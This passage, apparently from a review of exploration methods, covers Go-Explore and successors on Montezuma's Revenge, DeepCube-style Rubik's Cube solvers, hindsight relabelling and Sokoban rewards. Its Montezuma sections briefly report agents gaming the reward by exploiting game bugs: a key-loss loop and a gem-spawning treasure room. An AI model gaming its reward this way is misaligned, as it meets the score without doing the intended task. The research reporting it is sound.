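Go-Explore, the Uber team's own method, produces the recordings automatically. It keeps an archive of places it has reached, which it calls cells. In the simplest version, it shrinks the screen to 11 by 8 pixels with eight shades of grey, and all screens that look the same at this size count as one cell. It then repeats four steps:

1. It chooses a cell from the archive, preferring cells it has rarely visited or that recently led to new ones.
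2. It returns to that cell by restoring a saved copy of the game.
3. It takes up to 100 random actions, repeating the previous action 95% of the time.
4. It adds any new cells to the archive, each with a saved game and the actions that led there. If it has reached a known cell with a higher score, or with the same score in fewer steps, it keeps the new route.

The archive prevents detachment because a cell stays available no matter how long the program explores elsewhere. Restoring the saved game prevents derailment because the program returns to the cell without making any moves. This phase uses no neural network. The long runs of repeated actions help for the same reason as in Mountain Car.

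The result is a list of actions that works only if the game behaves identically every time. In a second phase, the program adds randomness to the game and trains a policy using its best runs as demonstrations, working backwards from the end of each. Training succeeded in 40% of attempts with one demonstration and in all five attempts with ten.

The Uber team also tried a version that used game-specific knowledge. Its cells combined the explorer's position, the room, the level and the rooms where he had found the keys he was carrying, rather than using shrunken screens. Hand-written code extracted this information from the image. The table gives averages from the 2019 paper.

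| | Shrunken screens | Game-specific cells |
|---|---|---|
| Rooms found while exploring | 35 | 238 |
| Frames needed to finish level 1 | 640 million | 57.6 million |
| Frames needed to train the policy | 4.35 billion | 4.59 billion |
| Score of the final policies | 43,763 | 666,474 |

Only 57 of the 100 runs with shrunken screens finished level 1, and the figure of 640 million frames excludes the other 43. Every run with game-specific cells finished at least seven levels. The game-specific knowledge made finishing the first level about 11 times faster and the final score 15 times higher. The designers replied to critics of this version that such knowledge is easy to provide, that the final network still plays from the screen image alone, and that the version without the knowledge also set a record.

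### Sticky actions and restored games

Go-Explore's first results started a dispute about what the benchmark should allow. Researchers at first made the agent wait a random time, up to 30 frames, before acting, to stop programs from succeeding with memorised button presses. Under a stricter rule, called sticky actions, the game has a fixed chance at each frame, usually 25%, of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. If a memorised route changes action 20 times, the chance that every change takes effect on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%.

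Ecoffet and colleagues first tested their policies only with random waiting times. After objections, they tested the same policies with sticky actions, a stricter rule, and then trained new policies under that rule.

| Training and test conditions | Shrunken screens | Game-specific cells |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested with random waits | 35,410 | 469,209 |
| Same policies tested with sticky actions | 19,540 | 72,543 |
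| Trained and tested with sticky actions | 33,836 | 281,264 |

Sticky actions cut the first policies' scores by 45% and 85%, so these policies evidently relied on precise timing. Retraining recovered most of the loss for the simpler version and more than half for the other. Even the lowest of these scores was above RND's.

The other objection was that Go-Explore had explored a game without randomness and could restore any saved position, while RND had to play from the beginning each time. Ecoffet and colleagues replied that most practical training takes place in simulators, which programmers can make predictable and restore at will. If only the finished policy has to handle randomness, they saw no reason to make exploration harder. They added that the program could also return to a cell by replaying its actions, although restoring saved games let it finish the first level 45 times faster.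 But they accepted that some problems have no simulator, and proposed separate benchmarks for the two cases. They also acknowledged that RND still held the record when randomness applied throughout training.

The reply is convincing for problems with a good simulator. It also means that the scores of Go-Explore and RND don't measure the same ability, because getting back to a distant room is a large part of RND's task, which Go-Explore skips by restoring saved games. The 2021 version of the method, published in *Nature*, added a variant that learns a policy for returning to cells, so it can handle randomness throughout. In that paper, the version that restores saved games scored 43,791 without game-specific knowledge.

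Exploring without randomness has another drawback, which the designers call the busy-highway problem. A program may find a route across a highway that works only if every car arrives at exactly the same moment each time. It will choose this route over a longer one that uses a bridge, and later training cannot make the crossing reliable.

### Tree search guided by novelty

In 2026, Mhammedi and Cohan separated the two advantages that critics had objected to. Their method, Go-With-Uncertainty, restores saved games but explores with sticky actions. It runs four groups of 32 copies of the game, and each group proceeds as follows:

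1. Every copy picks a random action and mostly holds it for 5 to 15 steps, stopping early if it earns points or loses a life.
2. The program finds the best surviving copy, which is the one with the most points. If several are tied, it takes the one whose screen has the largest RND error.
3. Copies that lost a life restart from the best survivor's position. If every copy lost a life, they all go back to positions saved one to three rounds earlier.
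4. After 10 to 20 rounds, all copies move to the best position.

Mhammedi and Cohan explain the benefit of copying survivors with an imaginary tree. At each level, one branch leads towards the goal and the other into a trap, where two thirds of all further moves are fatal. A single random walker gets through 20 levels with probability 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. With copying, if a share x of the population is on the right path at one level, the expected share at the next level is

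3x/(2(1 + 2x))

The share of copies on the right path starts at 1, falls to 1/2, then 3/8, and never drops below 1/4. In a population of 32, about eight copies stay on the right path at any depth. The example depends on wrong turns being fatal. If the traps were harmless, the share would halve at every level and copying wouldn't help. Many mistakes in Montezuma's Revenge are fatal, but a wrong turn of a Rubik's Cube doesn't end the game.

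Survival alone isn't enough in Montezuma's Revenge either. When the program chose survivors at random instead of by points and novelty, it never finished the first level in eight runs. The method therefore still needs RND's novelty estimate, but uses it to choose which saved game to continue from instead of as a reward for training a policy.

After 400 million frames, the best route from each of 100 runs scored 98,249 points on average. Policies trained backwards from these routes averaged 196,312, more than four times what Go-Explore scored without game-specific knowledge. The worst of ten training runs reached 130,501.

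The amount of play is harder to compare, but the totals are similar, at roughly 19 to 24 billion frames for the newer version of Go-Explore and 25 billion for the 2019 version. In the newer version, each policy learned from ten demonstrations, which took ten exploration runs and 4 billion frames to produce. Training then took 15 to 20 billion frames. In the 2019 version, only 57% of runs produced a usable demonstration, so getting ten demonstrations took about 21 billion frames, and training took another 4.35 billion. The newer version explores with far fewer frames, but most of that reduction is offset by longer policy training.

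Mhammedi and Cohan describe their results as free of domain-specific knowledge, but this is true of the novelty estimate, not the whole procedure. Their program found a previously unknown bug in which the explorer jumps from a rope onto the skull's platform, loses a key and earns points for it. Since the key in the first room reappears after a while, the program could repeat this forever and never leave the level. They stopped it with a filter that compares part of the screen with recorded images of that room. Some of their best policies also wait near the first room for the key to reappear instead of travelling to collect others. Mhammedi and Cohan regard this as a legitimate feature of the game, and some levels do require that key more than once.

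### Learning without restored games

Lintunen and Machado gave their agent, Wayfarer, neither advantage. It plays a single copy of the game from the beginning each time, with sticky actions. To explore further than single actions allow, it learns options, short skills it can select like single actions.

Wayfarer first learns features of the screen that change slowly as it plays. Such a feature may stay almost constant while the explorer moves around one part of a room and change when he passes through a bottleneck into another part. The agent trains ten options, one to increase and one to decrease each of five features. An option has a 20% chance of ending at each step, so it lasts five steps on average. The agent can reach the first key with a handful of options instead of 70 separate decisions.

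The agent also learns to predict which action it took from the screens before and after. This encourages the network to represent what the agent controls rather than things it can't influence, such as passing traffic in another game.

After 200 million frames, Wayfarer averaged 4,187 points over five runs. DreamerV3 averaged 1,829, and DQN again scored 0. Some of Wayfarer's options also worked in rooms the agent had never seen. One option learned in the first room moved the explorer right and down a ladder, and it did the same in the next room while avoiding skulls.

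| Method | Average score | Restores saved games? | Game-specific help |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 1,829 | No | None |
| Wayfarer | 4,187 | No | None |
| RND | 8,152 or 11,347 | No | None |
| Agent57 | About 11,000 | No | None |
| BYOL-Hindsight, a later bonus method | About 14,500 | No | None |
| Go-Explore, shrunken screens | 43,763 | Yes | Removal of demonstrations that used a bug |
| Go-With-Uncertainty | 196,312 | Yes | Filters for two bugs |
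| Go-Explore, game-specific cells | 666,474 | Yes | Position, room, level and keys |

Every program in the table that restores saved games scores higher than every program that doesn't. Go-With-Uncertainty has this lead even before it trains a policy. After 200 million frames, the same number Wayfarer used, it had found routes worth 76,014 points on average, about 18 times Wayfarer's score. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference because it sets the best route found against the average of a policy's attempts. Go-With-Uncertainty's lead doesn't depend on the game being predictable, because it explored with sticky actions.

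### General-purpose models

A person who sees the first room knows at once that the key matters. General-purpose AI models that accept images can recognize this too, but the only published score for such a model in this game is from GPT-4o, which is now old. In *Exploration with Foundation Models*, Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025) showed it four recent frames and asked which action it would take to beat the game. It identified the key as the goal but mistimed its moves and scored 0. In Freeway, where the player mainly has to keep moving up across a road, it scored 21 without further training, compared with 29.6 for a person.

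Newer tests have left out Montezuma's Revenge. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested models including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 Atari games, pausing the game while the model decided what to do. The researchers chose games that a person could understand from a 30-second clip, a rule meant to exclude games with sparse feedback. Programs trained with PPO on one game each came first in 14 of the 16 games where such programs were available. The models often misjudged how objects were moving, which would also be a problem with the rolling skull in Montezuma's Revenge.

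These results don't show that current models are bad at exploring. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the newer model needed fewer actions than the human baseline to solve levels in a set of unfamiliar interactive environments. Testing a language model on Montezuma's Revenge would give results that are hard to interpret, because the model was probably trained on descriptions of the game and its levels. A high score might reflect that knowledge and well-timed jumps more than an ability to explore.

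### What a score can establish

A program that scores high in Montezuma's Revenge has found, with or without help, a long sequence of actions that random play would almost never find, but it may still explore poorly elsewhere. Adrien Ali Taïga and colleagues tested this in 2020 by adding different novelty bonuses to the same learning algorithm. Catacora Ocana and colleagues summarise the finding as showing that good performance in one game that is hard to explore doesn't indicate good performance in others. They add that RND does badly in environments with irrelevant moving objects or where the agent has to retrace its steps.

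Results on Pitfall, another Atari game with rare rewards, give the same impression. RND scored −3. Go-Explore with shrunken screens found 22 rooms but no rewards, probably because many of the game's rooms look identical. Wayfarer also failed to score above zero, and in Skiing it did much worse than random play. Go-With-Uncertainty is the best counterexample. It averaged 101,972 in Pitfall and solved several simulated robot tasks with sparse rewards. But Mhammedi and Cohan adjusted what counted as failure for each type of task and, in the robot-hand tasks, added a reward for first touching the object, so the results support the general approach more than one fixed program.

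The score also doesn't show which part of a program was responsible. *TopoExplore* (2026) added a measure of the explored area's shape to Go-Explore and compared the new version with the original over 200 random seeds. The new version also had cues about doors and keys, and the paper attributes its gain in Montezuma's Revenge to those cues. Testing Go-Explore with the cues alone would settle the matter, but this had not been done.

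Reported scores for the same algorithm can differ widely. Sasso and colleagues list 544 points for Rainbow, an improved DQN, after 25 million steps, while Lintunen and Machado list 40 for a different implementation after 50 million.

Points are an imperfect measure of exploration within the game, too. The best run of Go-Explore with game-specific cells scored 18,003,200, almost 15 times the human record, by finishing 1,441 levels. All levels after the third are nearly identical, so most of this score came from repeating known routes at about 12,500 points per level. In an earlier part of the experiment, 51 of the 57 successful runs with shrunken screens exploited a bug that lets the explorer stay in a treasure room where gems keep appearing. The number of different rooms visited would be a better measure, but many papers don't report it.

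A final score also doesn't show how much experience the program needed. Each Go-With-Uncertainty policy took 19 to 24 billion frames, or 10 to 13 years of continuous play at the game's normal speed. Wayfarer used 200 million frames, or about 39 days. For this reason, ARC Prize counts actions as well as completed levels.

Researchers could learn more about a policy by changing the game after training. *JAXtari* (2026), a fast reimplementation of Atari games, includes ready-made versions of Montezuma's Revenge in which skulls roll instead of bouncing, snakes move, dark rooms are visible or the explorer jumps higher. If a skull moved differently, a policy that had learned to watch it should cope, but one that had learned only when to press jump would probably walk into the skull.

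## Rubik's Cube: learning that starts from the solved state

A learner that starts from fully scrambled cubes may never receive a reward, because random play almost never solves them. According to McAleer and colleagues, earlier solvers produced by evolutionary algorithms reliably solved only cubes up to five moves from the goal. Their solver, DeepCube, avoids the problem by starting its training from the solved cube.

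The player can undo every turn, so a solved cube given k random quarter turns is at most k quarter turns from solved. Scrambles of different lengths therefore supply positions at known distances from solved, but only roughly, because turns can cancel. Each quarter turn changes the distance by exactly one, so after k turns the true distance is k, k − 2, k − 4 or a smaller number in the same series.

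### Autodidactic Iteration

McAleer and colleagues call their training method Autodidactic Iteration. It trains a neural network that takes a cube position as input and produces two outputs, an estimate of the position's value and a probability for each of the 12 quarter turns. Each round has four steps:

1. The program scrambles a solved cube with k random turns and saves every position along the way. It repeats this many times.
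2. From each saved position, it tries all 12 turns and uses the network to estimate the value of each result.
3. It adds the reward for each turn to the estimated value of the result. The highest total becomes the target value for the saved position, and the turn that produced it becomes the target move.
4. It adjusts the network towards these targets, giving a position that took D turns to reach a weight of 1/D.

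The target value is therefore

target(s) = the largest of R(s′) + V(s′) over the 12 positions s′ one turn away

where R is 1 if s′ is solved and −1 otherwise.

A small example is a puzzle with the numbers 0 to 6 in a circle on a dial, which the player can turn one click either way. It is solved at 0. Every position's value starts at zero, the solved position's value stays at zero, and each round uses the values from the round before.

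| Clicks from 0 | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −1 |

In round 1, a dial one click from solved gets 1 + 0 = 1 for the right move and −1 + 0 = −1 for the wrong one, so its target is 1. From every other position, both moves give −1. In round 2, a dial two clicks away gets −1 + 1 = 0 for moving closer and −1 − 1 = −2 for moving away, so the program can now pick the right move there. At three clicks, both moves still give −2. Round 3 corrects that value to −1.

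Correct values spread outwards from the solved state by one turn per training round, which is possible only because the training set includes positions next to the goal. Early targets for distant positions are based on guesses, which is a reason to give them less weight. McAleer and colleagues found that without this weighting, the network sometimes settled on a useless solution or its estimates diverged. In a scramble of 30 turns, the first three positions carry 46% of the total weight.

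### DeepCube's results

The network trained for 44 hours on about 8 billion cubes, including repeats. It saw at most one in every five billion possible positions, so it has to apply what it learned to positions it has never seen.

To solve a cube, DeepCube uses the network to guide a tree search. Starting from the scrambled cube, the search builds a tree of positions, favoring turns that the network scores highly and that the search has not yet tried often. Once the tree contains the solved cube, the program looks for the shortest route to it within the tree, which shortens the median solution by three moves.

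DeepCube solved all 640 test cubes within an hour each. Its median time was 10 minutes, much slower than Kociemba's hand-built program. Its median solution was 30 moves long, and in 55% of cases its solution was at least as short as Kociemba's.

Korf's shortest-path program was too slow for this test, so McAleer and colleagues compared it with DeepCube on 100 cubes scrambled with only 15 turns each. Both had a median of 13 moves, and DeepCube matched Korf's solution in 74% of cases. But on a few cubes DeepCube took more than 15 moves, so reversing the scramble would have been shorter.

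DeepCube's network reduced the search to an average of 1,136 positions per full scramble, compared with about 122 billion for Korf's program. DeepCube also learned techniques that people use, although it was not rewarded for them. It often made one turn, then another, and then reversed the first, which moves a few pieces while leaving most of the others in place. It also tended to complete a 2 × 2 × 2 block about halfway through a solution.

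### DeepCubeA

Agostinelli, McAleer and colleagues presented an improved version, DeepCubeA, in *Solving the Rubik's Cube with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search* (2019). Its network has a single output J, the estimated number of turns to the goal. Each training cube gets between 1 and 30 random turns, and the target is

J′(s) = 1 + the smallest J among the 12 positions one turn away

with J fixed at 0 for the solved cube. DeepCube's formula has no such fixed point, so adding the same number to every value would satisfy it equally well.

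The program calculates the targets with an older copy of the network and replaces this copy only when the training error falls below a threshold. Replacing it at every step sometimes made training unstable. The network learned to solve cubes near the goal first and more distant ones later, as in the dial example. It trained on 10 billion cubes in 36 hours.

DeepCubeA searches with a form of A*, a method that repeatedly extends the most promising route found so far. It ranks positions by

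0.6 × (moves made so far) + J

and extends the best 10,000 at a time. It solved all 1,000 test cubes, in 24 seconds on average. Of its solutions, 60.3% were as short as possible, 36.4% were two moves too long and 3.3% were four moves too long. It also found shortest solutions for the three cubes known to be 26 moves from solved.

The best hand-built solver was faster than DeepCubeA on typical cubes, finding shortest solutions in 2.2 seconds on average. It relied on detailed knowledge of the cube's mathematics and 182 gigabytes of tables, while DeepCubeA's network takes up 0.06 gigabytes. On the three cubes farthest from solved, the hand-built solver needed almost four hours per cube, while DeepCubeA needed 19 seconds.

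In another test, Agostinelli and colleagues trained the same network architecture on exact distances to the solved state, computed by the optimal solver. The new network was more accurate for cubes with 20 or more scrambling turns, but it did worse than the original at guiding a simple greedy search on cubes with fewer turns. Exact distances for every training cube didn't produce a clearly better solver, which suggests that missing rewards were no longer the main limit on DeepCubeA.

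### Solvers since DeepCubeA

Later solvers still start training from the solved cube, but some no longer use rewards. *Self-Supervision is All You Need for Solving Rubik's Cube* (2021) criticises deep reinforcement learning as unstable and hard to tune. Its solver, EfficientCube, learns to predict the last turn of a random scramble, so it can undo that turn.

Chervov, Khoruzhii and colleagues (2025), in *A Machine Learning Approach That Beats Large Rubik's Cubes*, trained a network to predict how many random turns produced a given position. Their solver, CayleyPy, uses beam search. At each step it tries every turn from the positions it has kept, then keeps the results that look closest to solved, up to a fixed number called the beam width. The table compares solvers on DeepCubeA's 1,000 test cubes.

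| Solver | Shortest solutions | Average moves |
|---|---|---|
| DeepCubeA | 60.3% | 21.50 |
| EfficientCube | 69.6% | 21.26 |
| CayleyPy, beam width 262,144 | 75.4% | 21.14 |
| CayleyPy, beam width 16.8 million | 97.3% | 20.69 |
| CayleyPy, best of 26 networks | 98.4% | 20.67 |
| Hand-built optimal solver | 100% | 20.64 |

(One passage in the paper gives 97.6% for the 26 networks, but the paper also lists 16 cubes that they never solved optimally, which agrees with 98.4%.)

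Much of CayleyPy's improvement comes from searching more widely. A wider beam raised the share of solutions that were as short as possible from 75.4% to 97.3%, with no change to the network's design or the amount of training. Training on more than about 8 billion cubes brought no clear benefit. CayleyPy was the first learned solver for the 4 × 4 × 4 and 5 × 5 × 5 cubes. On a set of 4 × 4 × 4 scrambles from a contest with over a thousand teams, it averaged 46.5 moves, compared with 53.5 for the best contest entries combined.

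Morozov, Maksimov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Shortest Paths with Generative Flow Networks*, got good results with much less search. They train one policy to scramble the solved cube and another to unscramble it. Training pushes the two policies to agree on the probability of each path and penalizes long paths. They prove that if the average path is as short as possible, the policies use only shortest paths, though training only approximates this in practice. The table shows the share of ordinary 3 × 3 × 3 cubes solved within 100 steps.

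| Beam width | Morozov and colleagues | CayleyPy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.1% | 0% |
| 8 | 98.4% | 0.1% |
| 64 | 100% | 68.7% |
| 512 | 100% | 100% |

With a beam width of 262,144, the two solvers' solutions are almost equally long, at 21.20 and 21.15 moves. CayleyPy's weakness at small widths may come from its training labels, which are the numbers of random turns used to scramble each cube. After about 20 random turns, further scrambling hardly changes how far a typical cube is from solved, so the number of turns is a poor guide to which of two well-scrambled cubes is closer.

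Some solvers trained this way can solve puzzles that need more moves than their training paths contained. Morozov and colleagues trained a solver to sort 20 items by swapping neighbours, using paths of 50 swaps. It found shortest solutions for all 500 test arrangements, although a random arrangement needs about 95 swaps.

*Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning* (Ziarko, Bortkiewicz et al., 2025) describes a program that solved every test cube without search. Its network places positions near each other if they occur close together in time, and the program always moves to the neighbouring position that the network places nearest the goal. Its solutions averaged about 400 moves, four times as many as a beginner's method needs. The network learned from recordings of inefficient but successful solutions, so its training data included the solved state from the start.

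General-purpose language models can now write a program that solves the cube instead of learning to solve it themselves. *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that wrote such a program in a single attempt. The program averaged 19.72 moves on 300 scrambles, counting half turns as single moves, and took about 70 seconds per cube. The report compares this average with an "optimal" length of 20, but 20 is the most moves any scramble needs, and a typical one needs about 18.

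### Learning from scrambled cubes

In *Solving Rubik's Cube Without Tricky Sampling*, Lin and Liang (2024) tried to train a solver without starting near the solved state. They used the smaller 2 × 2 × 2 cube and replaced the missing reward with an estimate of distance.

Their program first takes a scrambled cube, makes some random turns and records how many turns separate each new position from the first. A network learns to predict this number from the two positions. The program then trains a policy with PPO, and the reward for each move is

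−log₁.₂(estimated turns from the new position to the solved cube)

An estimate of 10 turns gives a reward of −12.6, an estimate of 5 gives −8.8 and an estimate of 1 gives 0, so halving the estimated distance always adds 3.8. Solving the cube earns 100. As the policy improves, its attempts provide more training examples for the distance network. The final policy solved more than 99.4% of 50,000 scrambles without search.

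The method still relies on knowing the goal, because the distance network needs the solved position as an input to calculate the reward. The method also benefits from a special property of the cube. A sequence of turns moves the pieces in the same way from any starting position, so five turns between two scrambled positions provide much the same information as five turns from the solved cube.

The 2 × 2 × 2 cube is also a weak test of sparse rewards. It has about 88 million positions if each way of holding it counts separately, so a program making a million random moves a second would reach the solved position about every minute and a half. Lin and Liang expect the 3 × 3 × 3 cube to require a much larger network, but they did not test it.

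ConPoLe, the method in *Contrastive Reinforcement Learning of Symbolic Reasoning Domains* (2021), works on the full-sized cube and also plays forwards during training. It uses beam search to look for solutions to cubes scrambled with up to 20 random turns, then learns from the results. After 10 million training steps, it solved all 100 test cubes with the help of A* search. But its training cubes include some that are only a few turns from solved, which provide early successes that full scrambles don't.

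### Goal relabelling

An agent can also get rewards from failed attempts if the position where it ended up is treated as the goal. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced this technique, also known as goal relabelling. The agent's network takes the current state and the goal as inputs. After each attempt, the program stores the moves twice, once with the original goal and once with a goal that the agent reached.

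"Hindsight Experience Replay" demonstrates relabelling with a game in which the agent sees a row of n bits and has to turn it into a target row by flipping one bit at a time. A move earns 0 if it makes the rows match and −1 otherwise. Suppose the agent starts at 0000 with the target 1011 and goes through 1000 and 1100 to 1101. All three moves earn −1. Relabelling the attempt with 1101 as the target changes the last reward to 0, so the agent can learn from it as an example of success. This is valid because the target doesn't affect what a flip does.

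Without relabelling, DQN solved the game only up to 13 bits, which allow 8,192 rows. With relabelling, it solved the game with 50 bits, which allow about 10¹⁵ rows. Andrychowicz and colleagues point out that novelty bonuses wouldn't help, because there are far too many rows to explore. Relabelling works because the network can apply what it learned about one target to others.

Relabelling also helps policy gradient methods. In *Hindsight policy gradients* (2017), ordinary versions learned the bit-flipping game with 8 bits but did no better than chance with 16, while the version with relabelling learned reliably. Vazaios et al. (2025), in *Adaptable Hindsight Experience Replay for Search-Based Learning*, added relabelling to a tree-search planning program and tested it on 50-bit flipping and a maze. Too few relabelled examples left the program without enough successes, and too many made it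 forget earlier experience.

For the cube, *The DeepXube Software Package for Solving Pathfinding Problems with Learned Heuristic Functions* (Agostinelli, 2026) describes software that can relabel a failed search by using one of the deepest positions it found as a new goal. This wouldn't work in the same way for Sudoku, because a grid with two 7s in the same row isn't a solution to any puzzle.

### Backward curricula for mazes and robots

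A curriculum orders training tasks from easy to hard, and a backward curriculum does this by moving the starting position gradually away from the goal. Salimans and Chen took the starting positions for Montezuma's Revenge from a recording of a person's play, working backward from the end. In a maze or on a cube, a program can generate them by starting at the goal and making random moves. In a branching maze, some of these positions are in dead ends, so the agent also learns to leave them.

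Random moves lead away from the starting point faster in some games than in others. In a long corridor, 100 random steps from one end take the agent only about eight cells away on average, because it keeps turning back. But near the solved cube, most turns lead further away. Agostinelli and colleagues scrambled the cube with up to 30 turns. They used up to 500 moves for the 15-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle that never needs more than 80 moves to solve.

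The program can also make the scrambles harder as it learns. *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search* (Sahay, 2026) starts with one scrambling turn on the 2 × 2 × 2 cube and adds another whenever the program solves at least 90% of cubes at the current scramble length. DeepXube has an option to double the maximum scramble length once the program solves half of its training problems.

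It is harder to start a robot near its goal because many physical actions are hard to reverse. In one of Andrychowicz and colleagues' tasks, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a box and hold it at a target point in the air. They could not train it at first, so they started half the episodes with the box already in the gripper. They later found that they could use easier goals instead of easier starting positions, by putting some of the targets on the table, where the arm could move the box to them without lifting it.

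*Back-stepping Experience Replay with Application to Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains a soft snake robot with added backward moves that start from the goal. Its simplest test is again bit flipping, where every move is its own reverse. The backward moves helped DQN more with eight bits than with four. The program used them only for the first 1,000 rounds of training and then relied on ordinary play.

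### Why counting correct stickers fails

Counting correct stickers would make the cube's reward dense, but positions with the same count can be very different distances from the solved state. In the superflip, every piece is in its proper place but all 12 edge pieces are flipped, so 24 of the 54 stickers are wrong. Solving it takes 20 moves, counting a half turn as one move, and no position needs more. The checkerboard pattern also has 24 wrong stickers, but six half turns solve it.

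The number of correct stickers can also be a misleading measure of progress. If only two edge pieces are flipped, 50 stickers are correct. Every quarter turn from there moves 12 stickers onto faces where they don't belong and lowers the count to 40 or less. A program that always tries to increase the count would therefore get stuck there. A cube one quarter turn from solved has only 42 correct stickers, fewer than the cube with two flipped edges, which needs many more moves to solve.

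Neural networks can make a similar mistake. Ziarko and colleagues found that on well-scrambled cubes, comparing stickers was enough to tell with 90% accuracy whether two positions came from the same sequence of moves. A network trained on that task can therefore do well without learning how many moves separate two positions. To address this, they added comparisons between distant positions in the same sequence, where matching stickers are a less useful clue.

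*CubeBench* (2025) instead scores a cube from 0 to 7 by how many stages of a standard beginner's method are complete, such as forming a cross on the bottom face. This score reflects real progress better than counting stickers, but it doesn't change partway through a stage, and the moves for a later stage temporarily disturb earlier ones. It also gives the learner part of a human solution, whereas DeepCube and DeepCubeA learn their distance estimates from the rules and the goal alone.

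### Whether backward starts solve exploration

Lin and Liang argue that starting near the solved cube is a trick that may not carry over to other problems with sparse rewards. This is a fair objection to treating DeepCube as evidence of better exploration, because DeepCube never has to find the goal. Its starting position removes that difficulty before the network has learned anything. With 8 billion random attempts of 200 moves each, all from full scrambles, the chance of even one success would have been less than one in 25 million.

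Agostinelli and colleagues note that working backwards from a goal is a well-known technique from early AI planning programs. They state that their method needs a known goal, a model of what each move does and a way to run moves in reverse. The phrase "without human knowledge" in the title of the DeepCube paper therefore refers to solving strategies, not the rules.

Starting from the solved state is a legitimate way to solve the cube. Any player knows what a solved cube looks like and can reverse any turn, and the programs by Kociemba and Korf use the same information. But a player who knows the goal still doesn't know how to reach it from a new scramble. To find a route, DeepCube still needed billions of training positions, a network that could generalise from them and a tree search.

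This approach isn't possible in every game. An agent that has never seen the treasure in Montezuma's Revenge can't start next to it, and in Sudoku the completed grid is the answer the agent has to find. Agostinelli, who now maintains software built around these methods, acknowledges that the approach is also limited in problems with many dead ends, where most random walks get stuck and leave much of the space unexplored. He suggests adding novelty-based exploration or a learned curriculum.

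## Sokoban: learning when moves cannot be undone

In Sokoban, a single push can make a level unsolvable, and the game continues with no signal that this has happened. The small level below has walls (#), a player (@), two boxes ($) and two targets (.).

```
#######
# $@ .#
#     #
#  $ .#
#     #
#######
```

The player can solve it in 13 moves. One way is to go down, left and down, push the lower box right twice onto its target, walk round to the top left corner and push the upper box right three times.

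If the player starts by stepping left instead, the upper box moves into the corner. The player would have to stand inside a wall to push it out, so the level is lost after one move. The player can still go down twice and push the lower box onto its target. After five moves, the player is on the same square as in the correct solution and has earned the same reward under the usual scheme, which is 1 for the box minus 0.1 per move. The rewards first differ at move 13, when the correct solution ends. The lost attempt continues to the step limit, usually 120 moves.

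A box can also get stuck without being in a corner. In this level, a box against the left or bottom wall can only slide along that wall, and neither wall has a target. Altogether, a box can never reach a target from 8 of the 20 floor squares. Two boxes side by side against a wall also block each other permanently.

A Rubik's Cube is never more than 26 quarter turns from solved, however many bad turns an agent makes. In Sokoban, a bad move can make the puzzle unsolvable. The share of random attempts that are already lost can only grow as play goes on, so a longer step limit helps less and less.

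Learning from failure is also harder. When the only reward comes at the end, the agent cannot learn to tell lost positions from solvable ones until some attempts succeed.

### Complexity and the usual training levels

Joseph Culberson proved in 1997 that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, according to *Solving Hard AI Planning Instances Using Curriculum-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Feng, Gomes and Selman, 2020). This means that solving Sokoban levels of every size is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Few researchers expect to find a fast method for all such problems.

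As with NP-hardness, the result doesn't apply to levels of a fixed size. The usual 10 × 10 levels always have walls around the edge, which leaves 64 squares and at most 38 million arrangements of four boxes and a player. An ordinary computer can check all of these. The levels are hard for a learning agent because it starts without knowing the rules.

### The reward for each box

The rewards described earlier for Jumanji's Sokoban are the same as those in *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Weber, Racanière and colleagues, 2017). Weber and colleagues added the box rewards because random actions would almost never solve a level. The penalty for pushing a box off a target prevents the agent from collecting points by repeatedly moving the same box on and off.

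The box rewards are close to the reward shaping described earlier, with the number of boxes on targets as the potential. Unlike in that shaping, the agent keeps its 3 points if it runs out of time with three boxes in place. Solving the level is still always best, because even a solution that takes all 120 steps returns 2, while that timeout returns −9.

This reward is still rare, since as few as four moves in a 50-move solution earn anything other than −0.1. But the agent doesn't have to place all four boxes to earn something. If random play had an independent 1 in 20 chance of placing each box, it would place at least one in 19% of attempts, but all four in only one attempt in 160,000.

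*Potential-based Reward Shaping in Sokoban* (2021) compares agents trained with and without extra rewards, called shaping, on small, fixed sets of levels. With one box, where the shortest solutions averaged 6.5 moves, both agents learned to solve the levels, but shaping made learning about four times faster. With two or three boxes, the agent with shaping learned to solve the levels within 50,000 steps, while the agent without it solved only about 20%. Random play can find short solutions by chance, which helps explain why the agent without shaping could learn the one-box levels. Even if a level has only one six-move solution, random play finds it once in 4,096 attempts on average.

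Researchers who reward only complete solutions usually make early success easier in another way. *Solving Sokoban with forward-backward reinforcement learning* (2021) first trains an agent that plays backwards from the solved level. *Uncertainty-sensitive Learning and Planning with Ensembles* (2019) combines learning with planning. *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains language models, uses levels with one box and a solution of at most eight moves. These experiments differ from the usual four-box training in more than the reward, so they don't measure how much the box rewards help in that training.

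A paper may also call Sokoban a sparse-reward problem but train its agent with a denser reward. For example, *Solving Sokoban using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Landmarks* (2025) describes the game as a classic case of sparse rewards, but replaces the reward with the distance to a target position.

### Looking ahead with a learned model

Weber and colleagues' agent learns a model that predicts the next image and reward from the current image and an action. Before each move, the agent uses this model to simulate five steps for every possible first action. A second network condenses each simulation into a list of numbers, and the policy chooses a move based on these lists and the current image.

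The agent solved 85% of levels, compared with less than 60% for a standard network and 70% for a larger one. Simulating 15 steps instead of five raised the figure to over 90%. In a control experiment, the researchers replaced the model with one that only returned the current image, and the agent did far worse, so the extra computation alone doesn't explain the improvement.

A five-step simulation is too short to reach the end of a typical solution, which takes about 50 steps. Weber and colleagues suggest that short simulations still help because they reveal moves the agent can't recover from, such as pushing a box against the wrong wall.

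Random agents saw too few rewards to provide good training data for the model, so the researchers trained it on games played by a standard agent that had already partly learned Sokoban. That agent had achieved its first successes with help from the box rewards, not from the model.

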